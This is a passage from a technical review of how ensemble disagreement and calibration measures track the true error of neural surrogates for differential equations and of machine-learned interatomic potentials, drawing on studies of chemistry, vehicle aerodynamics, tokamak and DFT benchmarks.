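Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the reference error. On the Sine-Gordon wave equation, Dedalus runs on grids of 8, 16, 32 and 64 points per side differed from the full-resolution run by 39.6%, 19.7%, 8.5% and 2.9%. A first-order method with a full grid of 128 points would give nearly the same pattern, and its full-resolution run would have an error of about 2.9%, which is larger than the network's reported error of 1.8%. Interpolation between the grids could produce a similar pattern, so the reference error may be much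 smaller, but the 1.8% is hard to interpret without a test on a finer grid.

### Better references

Running the reference solver again on a finer grid reveals only errors that shrink with the grid spacing. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver for the catheter problem, and the results converged smoothly in all five cases. One bug left a boundary insulating when it should have been grounded, which changed the impedance by only 0.2%. Another program, written by a language model, never passed the electrode voltage to the equations it solved. Its results also converged, to an impedance 1.5 million times too small. Refinement also fails for chaotic flows, so for those *PDEInvBench* compares the distribution of energy over large and small eddies.

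Agreement with a solver built on a different method, such as FEniCSx in the PDEformer-2 comparison, is better evidence than agreement between two grids, because the two solvers have different numerical errors. But both programs may have received the same wrong boundary condition. They may also solve slightly different problems, as often happens with DFT. *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator* (2026) scored five interatomic potentials against DFT data whose settings differed from those of their training data, then against data with matching settings. The force errors fell by roughly 15% to 30% with the potentials unchanged. Testing against matching data measures how well a potential has learned its training method but hides any error in that method. Measuring how close the potential is to the physics requires a more accurate calculation,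 and part of the difference will probably come from the settings.

We can sometimes detect errors in a reference by checking it against a physical law. For example, the forces on the atoms of an isolated molecule must add up to zero. *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (2025) found unexpectedly large net forces in four data sets widely used to train potentials (ANI-1x, Transition1x, AIMNet2 and SPICE), which suggests that the original calculations used imprecise settings.

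An exact solution has no discretisation error, but few equations of practical interest have one. Testers can construct one by choosing a solution and adding a source term to the equation so that the solution satisfies it. Von Bargen and colleagues did this for heat flow in a five-dimensional ball. Such manufactured solutions can reveal coding mistakes. In *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026), one early test gave an observed order of convergence of −0.06, which means the errors grew slightly as the grid became finer. A solver that passes may still be inaccurate on the inputs people use, because the chosen solution is usually much smoother than the solutions those inputs produce.

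### Judging an output without a reference

If no reference is good enough, a tester might check how well the surrogate's output satisfies the equation, but a small residual can accompany a large error. Suppose the equation is Au = f, where u is the unknown field and A is a matrix that shrinks fields of a certain shape by a factor of 1,000. A prediction that is wrong by 0.5 in that shape leaves a residual of only 0.0005. In general, if σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any field, a residual of size ε can accompany an error as large as ε/σ. Problems with a very small σ are called ill-conditioned. One example is sound near a room's resonant frequency, where a tiny push sustains a large vibration, so a large false vibration violates the equation only slightly.

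Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*, found that lowering the residual can raise the error. They tested a method that adjusts a trained network separately for each input to lower the residual. On a turbulent Kolmogorov flow, the adjustment cut the residual by a factor of about 70 but raised the error from 8% to 21%. Their own network, trained to reduce the error and not the residual, had a residual five times as high but an error of 0.8%. On an easier flow, the same adjustment reduced the error from 3.6% to 1.2%.

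The error certificates mentioned earlier, which contain a voltage field and a current, avoid this problem. Among all voltage fields with the right values at the electrodes, the true one dissipates the least power, so the power of any other field gives a lower limit on the impedance. A similar rule for currents gives an upper limit. The true impedance lies between these limits, whatever program or network produced the fields. The checker accounts for rounding errors, and it caught all five planted bugs.

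*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* also applied the certificate to small networks that predict how to combine a few typical fields from solver runs. The certified interval contained the true impedance in all 32 tests. It was at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and 0.3% to 25% wide outside it. The study compared this with conformal prediction, which builds intervals from the networks' errors on held-out examples. Those intervals were designed to contain the true impedance 90% of the time, but they contained it in none of the 14 tests outside the training range.

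A correct certificate can be too loose to be useful. For a Fourier neural operator with a typical voltage error of 0.36 millivolts on a one-volt field, the interval was more than a thousand times as wide as the impedance. The power depends on how steeply the voltage changes, and the grid near the electrode has cells only a nanometre wide, so an error of 0.1 millivolts across one of them creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre.

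This kind of certificate works for steady, linear problems, and the Burgers equation is neither. The certificate also bounds only the numerical error, so it can't show that an equation describes heart tissue badly.

### Comparing the surrogate with a coarse and a fine solver

When no certificate is available, a tester can run the training solver and a finer version of it on the same input and compare both outputs with the neural simulator's. The table shows four possible results for a failure limit of 10%. It assumes a second-order solver and a fine grid with half the spacing, so the fine run's error is about a third of the difference between the two solver runs.

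| Surrogate vs. coarse | Coarse vs. fine | Surrogate vs. fine | Estimated error of fine run | Range of surrogate's true error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 15% | 0.3% | 14.7–15.3% | The surrogate fails |
| 1% | 20% | 20% | 7% | 13–27% | The surrogate fails by copying the solver |
| 12% | 13% | 2% | 4% | 0–6% | The surrogate passes and the coarse solver is wrong |
| 14% | 12% | 13% | 4% | 9–17% | Undecided |

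In the first case, more training data from the coarse solver near this input may help. In the second, that data would only reinforce the error, so the surrogate needs data from the finer solver. In the third, an ordinary comparison would give a false alarm, and adding the coarse solution to the training data would make the surrogate worse.

An ordinary comparison would pass the second case because the difference is only 1%. To find such failures, a tester has to run the fine solver on some inputs where the surrogate and the coarse solver agree, starting with those where the coarse grid is likely to be inadequate, such as Burgers inputs with low viscosity.

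Koehler and Thuerey's ratio is 1.0 in the second case and 1.1 in the fourth, so it barely separates a surrogate that has copied its solver from one that makes a different error of about the same size. The difference between the surrogate and the coarse solver does separate them, since it is 1% in the second case and 14% in the fourth.

The fourth case needs an even finer run or a solver that uses a different method. If the difference between successive runs does not shrink as the grid is refined, the system may be chaotic, or the grids may still be too coarse for the error to fall regularly. Either way, neither the Richardson estimate nor the ranges in the table apply.

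## How well disagreement tracks error in surrogates of differential equations

A tester with a reliable reference solver can check the disagreement score as well as the surrogate. For each input the solver has already run, the tester computes the disagreement and the error, then looks at how closely the two are related. There are several ways to measure this, and a score that does well on one can do badly on another.

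### Four measures

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points on a plot of error against disagreement follow a rising straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on the line and about 0 if there is no linear trend. Multiplying every disagreement by the same positive number does not change it, but a few inputs with huge errors can dominate it. The Spearman, or rank, correlation first replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only whether inputs with more disagreement tend to have larger errors.

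Recall at a flagged fraction measures how many of the failures disagreement finds, which neither correlation does. If a tester flags the 20% of inputs with the highest disagreement, for example, recall is the share of all failures that are in that 20%. Flagging 20% at random would find about 20% of the failures.

The fourth measure is calibration, or how closely the size of the spread matches the size of the error, which matters when the spread is used as an error bar. A common check is the z-RMS, the root mean square across inputs of the ratio of error to spread. A value of 1 means that the sizes match overall, and a value of 3 means that errors are typically three times as large as the spread.

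Suppose that a tester has solved ten Burgers inputs and set the failure limit at 10%:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Disagreement (%) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The only failure, input 10, has the fifth-highest disagreement, so a tester who flags the top four of the ten inputs finds no failures. Recall is therefore zero at a flagged fraction of 40%, even though the Pearson correlation is 0.79 and the rank correlation is 0.88, which most people would call strong. The z-RMS is 2.4. Multiplying every disagreement by 2.4 would bring it down to 1, but input 10 would still come fifth.

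A score can also be well calibrated on average and still be useless for ranking inputs. If the score gave all ten inputs a spread of 6.5%, equal to their root-mean-square error, the z-RMS would be 1 but the score would not separate input 10 from the rest. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty when they compare the spread between many runs of a forecast model with the forecast's error. According to *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025), comparing the average spread with the average error is not enough to establish calibration. Correcting a forecast can require a smaller spread even when the average spread is already below the average error.

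Small ensembles make calibration look worse than it is, because their spread is noisy. Suppose that the members' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that the true variance differs between inputs with a standard deviation equal to its mean. A line fitted to squared error against measured variance will then have half its true slope with five members and a fifth of its true slope with two. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examined this flattening in weather forecasts several weeks ahead, using groups of nine runs. Over about 85% of the area studied, the observed slope did not differ significantly from the slope expected from the small number of runs alone.

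### Sixteen ensembles of chemistry surrogates

*Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* reports both correlation and recall for a range of surrogates. The surrogates predict chemical reactions in interstellar gas. These reactions follow ordinary differential equations, in which quantities change over time but not across space. The reference solver, KROME, computes how the temperature and the amount of each substance change over 10,000 years from their starting values.

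The researchers built four datasets with 2,048 to 8,192 starting states each. The two primordial datasets follow nine substances through 46 reactions, and the two cloud datasets follow 37 substances through 287 reactions. One dataset of each kind also varies the strength of the radiation and the share of heavy elements. The amounts of these substances span up to 30 powers of ten, so the researchers measured errors in the base-10 logarithm, where an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

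The researchers compared four architectures. The fully connected network takes the starting state and the requested time and returns the state at that time. MultiONet processes the starting state and the time in separate networks, then combines the results. The other two are latent models, which compress the state into a few hidden variables, move these forward in time and expand the result back into a full state. One moves the variables forward with a learned differential equation and the other with a polynomial. The researchers tuned each architecture separately on each dataset, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

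For each ensemble of five, the table gives the Pearson correlation between the members' standard deviation and the error, across all predictions in the test set:

| Dataset | Fully connected | MultiONet | Latent differential equation | Latent polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Primordial, varied conditions | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Cloud | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
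| Cloud, varied conditions | 0.82 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The researchers group MultiONet with the fully connected network because both are plain networks that make few assumptions about the solution. All eight correlations for this group are above 0.5, and all eight for the latent models are below 0.5.

To measure recall, they defined a catastrophic error as one in the worst 1% for that surrogate and dataset. Flagging less than 20% of the fully connected group's predictions was enough to find more than 80% of the catastrophic errors on every dataset. Reaching the same recall with the latent models required flagging a much larger share. Lowering the threshold for a catastrophic error did not change the pattern.

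Of 100,000 predictions, 1,000 are in the worst 1%. Flagging 20,000 would find at least 800 of them, so about one flagged prediction in 25 is catastrophic, compared with one in 100 for random flagging. Up to 200 catastrophic errors would remain among the 80,000 unflagged predictions. The error at which the worst 1% begins also varies by surrogate. For MultiONet, it is a factor of two on the cloud data and a factor of nearly a million on the primordial data with varied conditions. A tester who uses a fixed error limit to define failure could therefore see quite different recall.

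The researchers attribute this to inductive bias, the assumptions about the solution built into a model's design. A latent model assumes that the chemistry follows a simple path through a few hidden variables. They suggest that this assumption leaves the ensemble members less room to differ, which makes their spread a worse guide to error but also makes the model more robust when it runs on its own predictions.

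The spreads support this only in part. On the cloud data with varied conditions, the latent polynomial ensemble had an average spread of 0.68, almost five times that of the fully connected ensemble. Its average error was 1.40, however, and the correlation shows that its members did not differ most where the error was largest. On the primordial data with varied conditions, the latent differential-equation ensemble had an average spread of 0.82 and an average error of 0.78. It looks well calibrated on average, but the correlation between its spread and error was only 0.28.

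Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison. On both cloud datasets, the latent models had a median relative error of almost 100%, so they had hardly learned the problem and were too inaccurate to deploy. The primordial data with varied conditions allow a fairer comparison, because the average error was similar for a single MultiONet (0.61) and a single latent differential-equation model (0.69). Averaging the predictions of five MultiONets reduced the error to 0.25, whereas averaging five latent models gave an error of 0.78. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between members, which are also the errors that disagreement measures.

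All test inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. The researchers expect the spread to grow on unfamiliar inputs, but they say this needs further investigation because the members could also agree on a wrong answer there. An astrophysical simulation would call the surrogate repeatedly, which can quickly produce unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers fed each surrogate's output back in after every ten recorded times, the average error of MultiONet on the last dataset rose from 0.12 to 0.94. They suspect that the predicted states had drifted outside the training data. The recall figures are for predictions made without this feedback.

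### Average error and the error on one input

The networks in each chemistry ensemble differed only in their seed. Yen and colleagues used their roughly 46,000 networks to test what such an ensemble can show about the error on a single input. They chose problems with exact solutions, so solver error did not affect the results.

The first problem was to turn a polynomial u into the function 0.5 du/dx + 2u². For each network design, the researchers drew 50 training sets of 250 polynomials and trained 15 networks with different seeds on each, which gives 750 networks. For each test polynomial, they found the error that 80% of the 750 networks stayed below. They then estimated this error bound from only the 15 networks that shared a training set, since someone building a surrogate normally has only one training set.

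Suppose that 80% of all networks have an error below 2% on some polynomial. An estimate below 1.8% or above 2.2% is then off by more than 10%. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over the 50 training sets, when the networks learned from 125 points of each output function:

| Network design | Test functions with an estimate off by more than 10% | Off by more than 30% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 64.7% | 15.6% |
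| DeepONet with a polynomial-based network | 64.5% | 15.4% |
| Fourier neural operator | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Kernel neural operator | 44.5% | 2.1% |

A DeepONet combines one network for the input function with another for the position in the output. MultiONet is an adaptation of DeepONet. A kernel neural operator computes each output value from a learned weighted average over the whole domain.

The same 15 networks estimated the average error over all test functions well, regardless of their training set. However, ensembles of Fourier and kernel neural operators trained on only ten output points tended to overestimate it. An ensemble can therefore estimate a surrogate's average error well but its error on a single input poorly.

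The second problem was a steady form of the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a material separates into two phases. Yen and colleagues used ten training sets and ten seeds for each design. On coarse grids, the error estimate was usually off by more than 10% for fewer than one test function in ten, but this became more common on finer grids. On the finest grid, DeepONet ensembles sometimes severely underestimated the error on a test function. Ensembles of Fourier neural operators could also underestimate the error, but their errors were so small that this may not matter in practice.

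These estimates use the networks' true errors, which a tester cannot know without running the solver, so the study does not directly measure how well disagreement tracks error. A likely reason for the poor estimates is that all 15 networks lack the same training examples, and changing the seed does not add them.

### Inputs outside the training range

Ensembles had their best results under distribution shift in an earlier study, *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*. Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) trained Fourier neural operators on three related equations, the simplest of which is the heat equation. The input is a single number, such as the diffusivity, which sets how fast heat spreads. For the heat equation, they trained on 400 examples with diffusivities from 1 to 5 and, for the largest shift, tested on diffusivities from 7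 to 8.

They compared an ensemble of ten with three cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty from one network. Their main measure, the normalised mean rescaled confidence interval (n-MeRCI), is

n-MeRCI = (τ · mean spread − mean error) / (largest error − mean error)

Errors here are absolute differences. The factor τ is the 95th percentile of the ratio of error to spread, so multiplying every spread by τ makes the spreads cover 95% of the errors. An ensemble scores well if these scaled intervals are narrow where errors are small, and poorly if they have to be wide everywhere. If the mean error is 0.02 and the largest is 0.10, an n-MeRCI of 0.05 means that the scaled spread averages 0.024, and 0.8 means that it averages 0.084. Multiplying by τ removes the effect of the spread's original size, so n-MeRCI does not test calibration.

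On the heat equation, the ensemble scored 0.05 and the other methods about 0.8. As the shift grew, the ensemble's spread continued to follow the error, while the methods that need less computation got worse. Mouli and colleagues examined the networks to explain this and found that the members' weights and internal values differed even on familiar inputs. The last layer turned these values into nearly the same output on familiar inputs, but into different outputs on unfamiliar ones.

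The paper's own method, DiverseNO, is designed to get this behaviour from one network with several output heads. An extra term in the training objective rewards differences between the heads' weights. The builder makes this term as strong as possible while keeping the error on familiar inputs within 10% of the best value. DiverseNO's n-MeRCI was 2 to 70 times better than the other low-compute methods' and comparable to the ensemble's. With a similar amount of computation, its mean squared error was 49% to 80% lower than the ensemble's on one test problem.

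These problems are much simpler than most uses of a surrogate. Each of the three equations had fixed initial and boundary conditions and only one varying parameter, so test inputs could differ from the training data only in that parameter. Mouli and colleagues also tried other problems, including a two-dimensional one, but larger surrogates have given less consistent results. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) points out that disagreement can correlate with error on unfamiliar inputs without measuring distance from the training data. Disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs only if the ensemble's members happen to extrapolate differently.

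To test how well disagreement tracks error, Tangsali and colleagues trained five networks to predict the pressure and friction on the surface of a car. The training data covered 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail. They tested the ensemble on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estate cars.

The raw spread was much too small. On fastbacks, the z-RMS was 3.05, and intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained 68%. Tangsali and colleagues then fitted one scale factor for each predicted quantity on another 100 fastbacks. These factors, which ranged from 2.6 to 3.4, raised coverage to 95.4% on the new fastbacks and brought it to 94.7% on each of the other two body styles. A poorly calibrated ensemble can therefore be easy to correct if some solver runs are available.

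Rescaling the spread cannot improve how well it ranks the errors. Across the surface of a single car, the rank correlation between spread and error was about 0.55 for all three body styles. A Gaussian process, which in this study also learned the size of the surrogate's remaining errors from the training data, reached 0.71 to 0.73. All the uncertainty scores helped in choosing which cars to send to the solver, but Tangsali and colleagues call the improvement modest.

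They also measured how well the ensemble's spread separates the new body styles from fastbacks, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar car has a larger spread than a randomly chosen fastback, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC was 0.88 for estate cars but only 0.56 for notchbacks, whose uncertainty range includes 0.5. Missing the notchbacks matters less because the pressure error on them was only about 4% higher than on fastbacks. On estate cars, the pressure error rose by 35% but the spread by only 11%, so the ratio of error to spread rose by about a fifth, which a scale factor fitted on fastbacks cannot correct.

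Tangsali and colleagues ran no ensemble on their other two datasets, but they tested Monte Carlo dropout, which also uses the spread between predictions. On aerofoils, its spread also grew less than its error when the angle to the airflow went outside the training range. On simulated car crashes, the structure mostly sprang back after the impact in two of the seven test designs. The error on these two was 1.8 times that on the other five, but the spread was about 11% smaller. A check on the input range would have missed them too, because all seven designs were within the range of the training designs.

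### A withdrawn correlation and a silent alarm

*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, November 2026) shows how much these results can depend on the details of an ensemble. It tests surrogates that predict how fast instabilities grow at the edge of the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. An earlier version reported a rank correlation of 0.69 between spread and error, but one ensemble member had not finished training when the ensemble was scored. With all members fully trained, the correlation on familiar inputs was about zero. Vakhshouri, who works at a company that develops such surrogates, withdrew the earlier number and explains that errors on familiar inputs were nearly uniform, so any score would have had little difference to rank.

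To create a shift, Vakhshouri trained five networks on plasmas with a less triangular cross-section and tested them on 11,664 more triangular ones. The average error rose by about a quarter. Error bars designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so in 85.3% of the shifted cases. Vakhshouri set an alarm at a level of spread that only about 1% of familiar inputs exceed.

The alarm went off for only 2% of the shifted cases, and 92% of those were misses. It therefore caught misses in about 1.8% of all shifted cases, or roughly one miss in eight. The spread ranked the misses well overall (AUROC 0.86), so a lower threshold would have found more of them but also raised more false alarms. A threshold based on familiar inputs can be far too high to find failures on unfamiliar ones.

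Vakhshouri also measured how far each input was from the training data, without using the networks' predictions. An alarm based on this distance flagged 22% of the shifted cases. Together, the two alarms flagged 22.7% and found about 60% of the misses. Vakhshouri had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the planned tests.

The ensemble did better with larger changes. Using a second group of surrogates, Vakhshouri scored plasmas from real or planned tokamaks. The alarm went off for all three machines that were absent from the training data and for none of the three plasmas that were in it. For one of the absent machines, JET in Britain, the surrogate predicted a growth rate of 0.11 and the solver gave 1.81. In another test, the ensemble members disagreed strongly on a plasma from the American DIII-D tokamak, even though its overall properties, such as size,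 field and current, were within the training range. Its pressure was more concentrated at the centre than in any typical training example, which a check on those overall properties could not detect. Both tests involve only a handful of plasmas.

### What good tracking depends on

Disagreement can rank inputs by error only if the errors differ enough. Vakhshouri's familiar inputs are the extreme case of errors that differ too little. For another fusion surrogate, *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) found that error rose steadily with the spread of a five-member ensemble. The surrogate's errors varied widely and were largest in strongly elongated plasmas close to the reactor wall. In the Burgers benchmark, Musekamp and colleagues found correlations from 0.41 to 0.94 depending on the equation, which also suggests that how well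 disagreement tracks error depends heavily on the physical problem.

For disagreement to track error, the members' errors must also differ. In a structural-mechanics benchmark, *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between disagreement and error, since the members shared most of their error. A builder with some solver output can check for shared error by comparing the ensemble mean's error with a single member's. If averaging hardly reduces the error, as with the latent chemistry models, most of it is probably shared.

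A weak ensemble member can make disagreement appear to track error better than it does. Suppose that four of five members are exactly right on every input and the fifth is wrong by an amount that varies. The error of the ensemble mean is a fifth of that amount and the standard deviation is two fifths of it, so the two are perfectly correlated. But if the deployed surrogate is one of the four good members, it does not fail on any of the inputs with high disagreement.

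A similar effect may have contributed to one of the highest correlations in the chemistry benchmark, 0.80 on the cloud data. There, the main fully connected network had an average error of 0.035, while the mean of all five networks had 0.054. The mean cannot have a larger average absolute error than its members have on average, so the other four networks must have averaged at least 0.059. The correlation is therefore not clear evidence that the spread tracks the main network's errors. Testers should compute these measures for the surrogate they intend to use as well as for the ensemble mean.

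The evidence on architecture is mixed. MultiONet tracked its errors fairly well in the chemistry benchmark, but the closely related DeepONets gave the least reliable estimates for single inputs in the study by Yen and colleagues. The two studies used different problems and measures, so we can't rank the architectures in general from them. Ensemble size seems to matter less, since Cesar and colleagues gained little by going from two members to five.

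A tester uses disagreement to choose between inputs, and several of these measurements do not test that use directly. The chemistry correlations pool all predictions, and the 0.55 for cars compares points on the same car. Either could be high because some substances or some parts of a car are always harder to predict, even if the spread were useless for choosing between inputs. Recall for whole inputs at a fixed failure limit is closest to what a tester needs, but it is rarely reported. The test inputs also came from random sampling, a shifted range or existing designs. The correlation may be weaker among inputs found by searching for maximum disagreement, because some of them score highly only by chance.

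## How well disagreement tracks error in machine-learned interatomic potentials

In 2012, Artrith and Behler used disagreement between neural networks to choose new training data for an interatomic potential, and the method is now routine in the field. Researchers have tested it against DFT many times, on metals, liquids and molecules.

### Committees that trigger DFT calculations

At each step of a molecular dynamics run, the program uses the potential to compute the force on every atom, divides it by the atom's mass to get the acceleration, and updates the atoms' positions for a time step of about a femtosecond. Simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps, which is why researchers replace DFT with a network. A wrong force moves the atoms to the wrong places, sometimes into an arrangement unlike any in the training data, where the next forces may be less accurate still.

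To check for this during the run, all members of a committee, typically three to eight potentials, compute the forces for the same positions, and the program compares their spread with a threshold. If the spread is too large, the program pauses the run, sends the current structure to DFT, retrains the potential with the result and continues. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026), a review of more than seventy studies, calls this on-the-fly learning. The alternative is to choose a batch from a pool of saved structures.

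The method suits interatomic potentials because DFT can compute the energy and forces of a structure from that structure alone, whereas a Burgers solver has to start from the initial condition. One DFT calculation therefore checks one state, and the simulation generates physically plausible states to check as it runs. Sampling without guidance takes many more calculations. One training protocol needed 1,400 reference points to cover the four low-energy shapes of glycine, a very small molecule.

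Calling DFT only for unfamiliar structures can avoid most of the DFT calculations. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a simulation of lithium at its melting temperature that ran for half a microsecond without failing and needed only about 50 extra DFT calculations. A version that called DFT every 100 steps used 1,500 calculations and still failed. The first simulation decided when to call DFT using an extrapolation grade rather than a committee. This grade measures how far an atom's surroundings lie outside the range of the training data and needs only one model.

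The review is more cautious about committees, concluding that their disagreement correlates "only weakly and unreliably with true error in several recent comparisons". In one of these, on chemical reactions, the correlation was weak and changed from one round of training to the next. Selection by scores from a single pretrained network reached a target error in 38% fewer rounds than random selection for energies and 28% fewer for forces. But the review also reports a benchmark on crystal defects in which the disagreement of six pretrained potentials correlated with error, with rank correlations of 0.88 for energies and 0.70 for forces. It recommends using a committee if someone has checked its disagreement on the system in question.

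A committee also cannot flag structures that the simulation never reaches. An ordinary half-nanosecond simulation of acetylacetone at 350 kelvin showed no proton transfers between the molecule's two oxygen atoms, while a simulation biased towards structures on which the committee disagreed showed 90.

### Early tests on aluminium, a drug-like molecule and silicon

Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, trained eight networks on an aluminium surface at 300 to 1,000 kelvin and tested them on structures from a run at 1,500 kelvin. The errors in the forces were about ten times as large as the disagreement. They repeated the test on liquid water and on benzene, with a different kind of network for benzene. For each system, they looked for a multiple of the disagreement that the error stays below. The last column converts their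 90% figures into a threshold for a user who can tolerate force errors of 100 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström):

| System | Multiple that bounds 90% of errors | Multiple that bounds all errors | Disagreement threshold for a limit of 100 meV/Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 14 | 62 | 7 meV/Å |
| Liquid water | 7.7 | none | 13 meV/Å |
| Benzene | 1.4 | 8.2 | 71 meV/Å |

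The paper's text puts the disagreement threshold an order of magnitude above the tolerated error, but its measurements show that the threshold has to be an order of magnitude below it. For water, no multiple of the disagreement bounds all the errors, because the networks agreed exactly on some forces that were wrong.

A low disagreement threshold catches large errors but also flags many accurate predictions. For aluminium, forces with high disagreement had only slightly larger errors than the rest, so choosing structures at random would have produced a similar training set with less computation. For water and benzene, disagreement picked out structures with larger errors, along with many accurate ones.

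Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*, found a similar trade-off with ten networks for 3BPA, a flexible drug-like molecule. They trained on 100 structures at 300 kelvin and tested at 1,200 kelvin. They had difficulty catching nearly all the large errors with few false alarms unless they set the threshold near the 30th percentile of disagreement, which flags about 70% of predictions. With that many flags, false alarms can be few only if most predictions exceed the error limit. Giving the networks different sizes and settings increased their disagreement but did not make it a better guide to error.

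Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) tested a larger shift between training and test data in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*. They trained 30 networks on liquid silicon at five densities, expecting the liquid's many atomic arrangements to prepare the networks for solids, then tested them on eight crystal structures, two kinds of defect and a surface. On liquid silicon, the disagreement roughly matched the error. On the crystals, the error was up to about five times the disagreement, and for several crystal types the two were essentially unrelated. As the atoms around a missing atom settled into place, the disagreement changed by more than a factor of two, but the error stayed near 1 eV.

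Multiplying the disagreement by a constant would not have fixed this. The committee disagreed by about 2 meV per atom on two of the crystal structures, yet its energies were accurate for one and clearly worse for the other, which it wrongly ranked as less stable. A threshold at the highest disagreement seen in the liquid would have sent all the crystals and defects to DFT, including those the potential already described well.

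One reason is that the networks made similar errors. On unseen liquid structures, the correlation between the errors of two networks averaged 0.85. Training the networks on different samples of the liquid data did not reduce the correlation, which was 0.88. Several potentials can even predict the same false instability in a crystal.

### Accuracy, committee size and mixed training data

Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, examined what makes committee disagreement a reliable sign of error. They trained tungsten potentials with between 15 and 945 adjustable functions on stretched crystals, simulation snapshots and simple defects, then tested them on structures with more complex defects. They scored each structure by the largest deviation of any member of a six-member committee from the mean prediction, either for the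 energy or for the force on any atom.

To set the threshold, they used a rule from earlier work:

threshold = Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the training errors fall. The rule adapts to each potential but works badly for inaccurate ones. The 15-function potential had an overall force error of 172 meV/Å, so its threshold was high and it flagged very few of the new structures despite large errors on them. The 945-function potential had a force error of 51 meV/Å and flagged many more, and its disagreement followed the error more closely.

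Even with the most accurate potential, the energy criterion missed about 33% of the high-error cases and the force criterion about 16%. The criterion for single atoms was less reliable, passing some atoms with force errors of up to 1 eV/Å and flagging others with errors of only 0.05 eV/Å. The extrapolation grade flagged more than 99% of the test structures.

Shuang and colleagues then varied the committee from 3 to 30 members. The share of flagged structures became consistent only with ten or more members, twice the usual five. The rank correlation between disagreement and error showed no trend with committee size, so adding members affected how many structures were flagged more than how well they were ranked. Part of the effect on flagging may come from the score itself, because the largest of 30 deviations tends to exceed the largest of three even when the models differ by similar amounts.

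Lu and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, which kept growing until the committee had about 30 networks. It was then 2 to 2.5 times its value for four networks. If the predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, small-sample bias would explain a factor of about 1.25 at most. A threshold calibrated with one committee size is therefore not valid for another.

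Mixed training data caused a more serious failure. Shuang and colleagues trained on 30 stretched crystals and 30 small tungsten spheres, then tested only on structures with defects, all unlike either group. Disagreement about forces still correlated strongly with error, but the alarm flagged only 0.076% of the structures.

The threshold rule explains this. Forces are easy to predict in a slightly stretched crystal but hard to predict at the surface of a sphere. Suppose that half of the training errors are near 0.0001 eV/Å and half are near 0.1 eV/Å. Then Q₁ is close to zero, Q₃ is about 0.1, and the threshold is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 eV/Å. The disagreement on a new structure resembling a stretched crystal could be a thousand times the normal level for that group and still be below the threshold. Shuang and colleagues suggest sorting the training data into groups of similar structures and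 giving each group its own threshold, although training a separate committee for each group would take much more computation.

### Outside the training range

Disagreement should rise as a structure moves away from the training data. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested this on carbon, using 4,788 structures of diamond, graphite and graphene (a single sheet of graphite). They compared four ways to obtain 100 different models: bootstrap sampling of the training data, random initialisation of the parameters, Monte Carlo dropout with a tenth of the nodes switched off, and snapshots of one network saved at 100 points late in its training.

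On held-out structures similar to the training data, the four methods performed similarly. Bootstrap disagreement correlated most strongly with error but often underestimated it, probably because many training structures were successive frames of the same simulation. Snapshot ensembles did about as well as randomly initialised ensembles and needed one training run instead of 100.

The researchers then compressed and stretched each crystal in small steps and compared the predicted energies with DFT. Just outside the training range, the disagreement rose more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error continued to grow. This happened with all four methods and all three forms of carbon, though for graphene and graphite it appeared only when the researchers changed the spacing of the atoms by up to 20%. SchNet, a network that learns its own description of each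 atom's surroundings, also gave error estimates that were too small, and some of them levelled off.

For diamond, most DFT energies lay outside the predicted range even within a 10% change in spacing. When the crystal was stretched, the networks predicted that the energy would stay almost constant instead of rising. Ranking these structures by disagreement could therefore place one with a large error below one with a small error.

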